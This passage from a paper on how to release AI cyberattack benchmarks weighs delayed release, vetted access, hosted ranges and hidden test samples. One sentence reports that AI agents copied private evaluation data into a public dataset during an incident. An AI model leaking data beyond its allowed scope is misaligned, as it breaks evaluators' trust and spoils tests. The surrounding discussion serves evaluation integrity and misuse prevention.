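Publication rules now push authors both to share their materials and to guard against misuse. Lee and Brumley reproduce submission rules that require authors to list every file needed to evaluate their work and to justify any they can't share. The rules encourage redacted or synthetic substitutes. Li and colleagues completed a checklist on which authors describe the safeguards for any release with a high risk of misuse. Happe and colleagues want publication venues to also require authors to assess whether attackers or defenders benefit more and whether they could reverse the release.

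Other researchers may be unable to repeat a benchmark's results even when the whole benchmark is public. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests through programmes that give approved users access to models without the usual safeguards. They obtained the results for Mythos Preview in collaboration with Anthropic, and list no cost for that model. A researcher without the same access couldn't check the highest score, even after downloading every task.

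### Delayed release

A delay works best when it has a clear end. *MobileCybench* will release its remaining test flaws as the fixes ship. This protects users until then and later lets readers check more of the results. Ideally, authors would also wait until most users have installed each fix.

Waiting for a flaw to be fixed before publishing it can take a long time, because maintainers are struggling with the number of reports. Happe and colleagues write that the share of valid reports to cURL, a widely used networking tool, fell from a long-term average of 15% to 5% in 2025. The quality of the reports has since improved so much that the maintainers spend several hours a day on good ones. A benchmark held back until every flaw is fixed could be out of date before it is complete, so it makes sense to release flaws one at a time, as they are fixed.

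Delaying publication can also keep a test fair. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for handling many proposed code changes at once, keeps its answers and hidden verifiers private until the formal evaluation and plans to publish them afterward. The release will include a digital fingerprint of the files, so readers can confirm they have the version used for the reported results. Later evaluators will also know the publication date, so they can be more suspicious of high scores from models trained after it.

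There is no fix to wait for before releasing an attacker agent, so its authors could instead decide by comparing it with a plain coding agent running the same public model. If their agent is much better, they have a reason to withhold it. Once ordinary coding agents have caught up, withholding it no longer protects anyone.

### Vetted access

Manual approval keeps out casual misusers and gives the organisers a record of who has the files, but it can't control what happens after the download. OpenCyberRange forbids training on its ranges, but it would be hard to prove that a model had learned from them. A determined attacker could also lie on the form, and an honest independent researcher might not have the institutional address it asks for.

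The download page for the range files showed five downloads in the previous month. The restrictions may have discouraged people, or few researchers may have had the time and equipment to run eight company networks. Either way, very few outsiders can find mistakes.

Benchmark organisers could keep more control over a range by hosting it and letting researchers send in their agents, rather than offering it for download. The researchers would get scores and traces, while the vulnerable machines and solutions would stay with the organisers. Happe and colleagues discuss this idea, called structured access, for AI models, which companies can offer through an interface that records and limits their use. Hosting a range would cost more, and the traces might still reveal an unpatched flaw, so the organisers would have to review them before sharing them.

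One independent team could check a result without everyone getting access to the full material. The team would inspect that material, rerun a sample of the attempts and publish what it found. For a study like Heldt and colleagues', this would show whether the tests are fair, which is the most important question, without exposing the flaws.

### Hidden tasks run by a trusted evaluator

Hidden tasks protect best against published solutions, but readers must trust the evaluator's honesty and competence. For example, outsiders know about the router mistake in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it. If a second institution had full access to the range, readers would rely less on AISI to report its own errors.

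Private tasks can also leak. Heldt and colleagues note that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. When an agent runs on a company's servers, the company receives whatever the agent reads, so the developer of the model being tested may have access to hidden tasks.

Organisers could publish most of their tasks and keep a random sample hidden. Outsiders could then check the public tasks for faults, and a much lower score on the hidden ones would suggest that an agent had seen published solutions. The hidden sample has to be fairly large. If an agent solves 70% of 80 public tasks and 50% of 20 hidden ones, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +44 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. With 100 hidden tasks and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 34 points, which is good evidence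 of a real gap. Few organisers could afford to build 100 hidden company networks, so this method is much more practical for CTF tasks and single vulnerabilities than for ranges.
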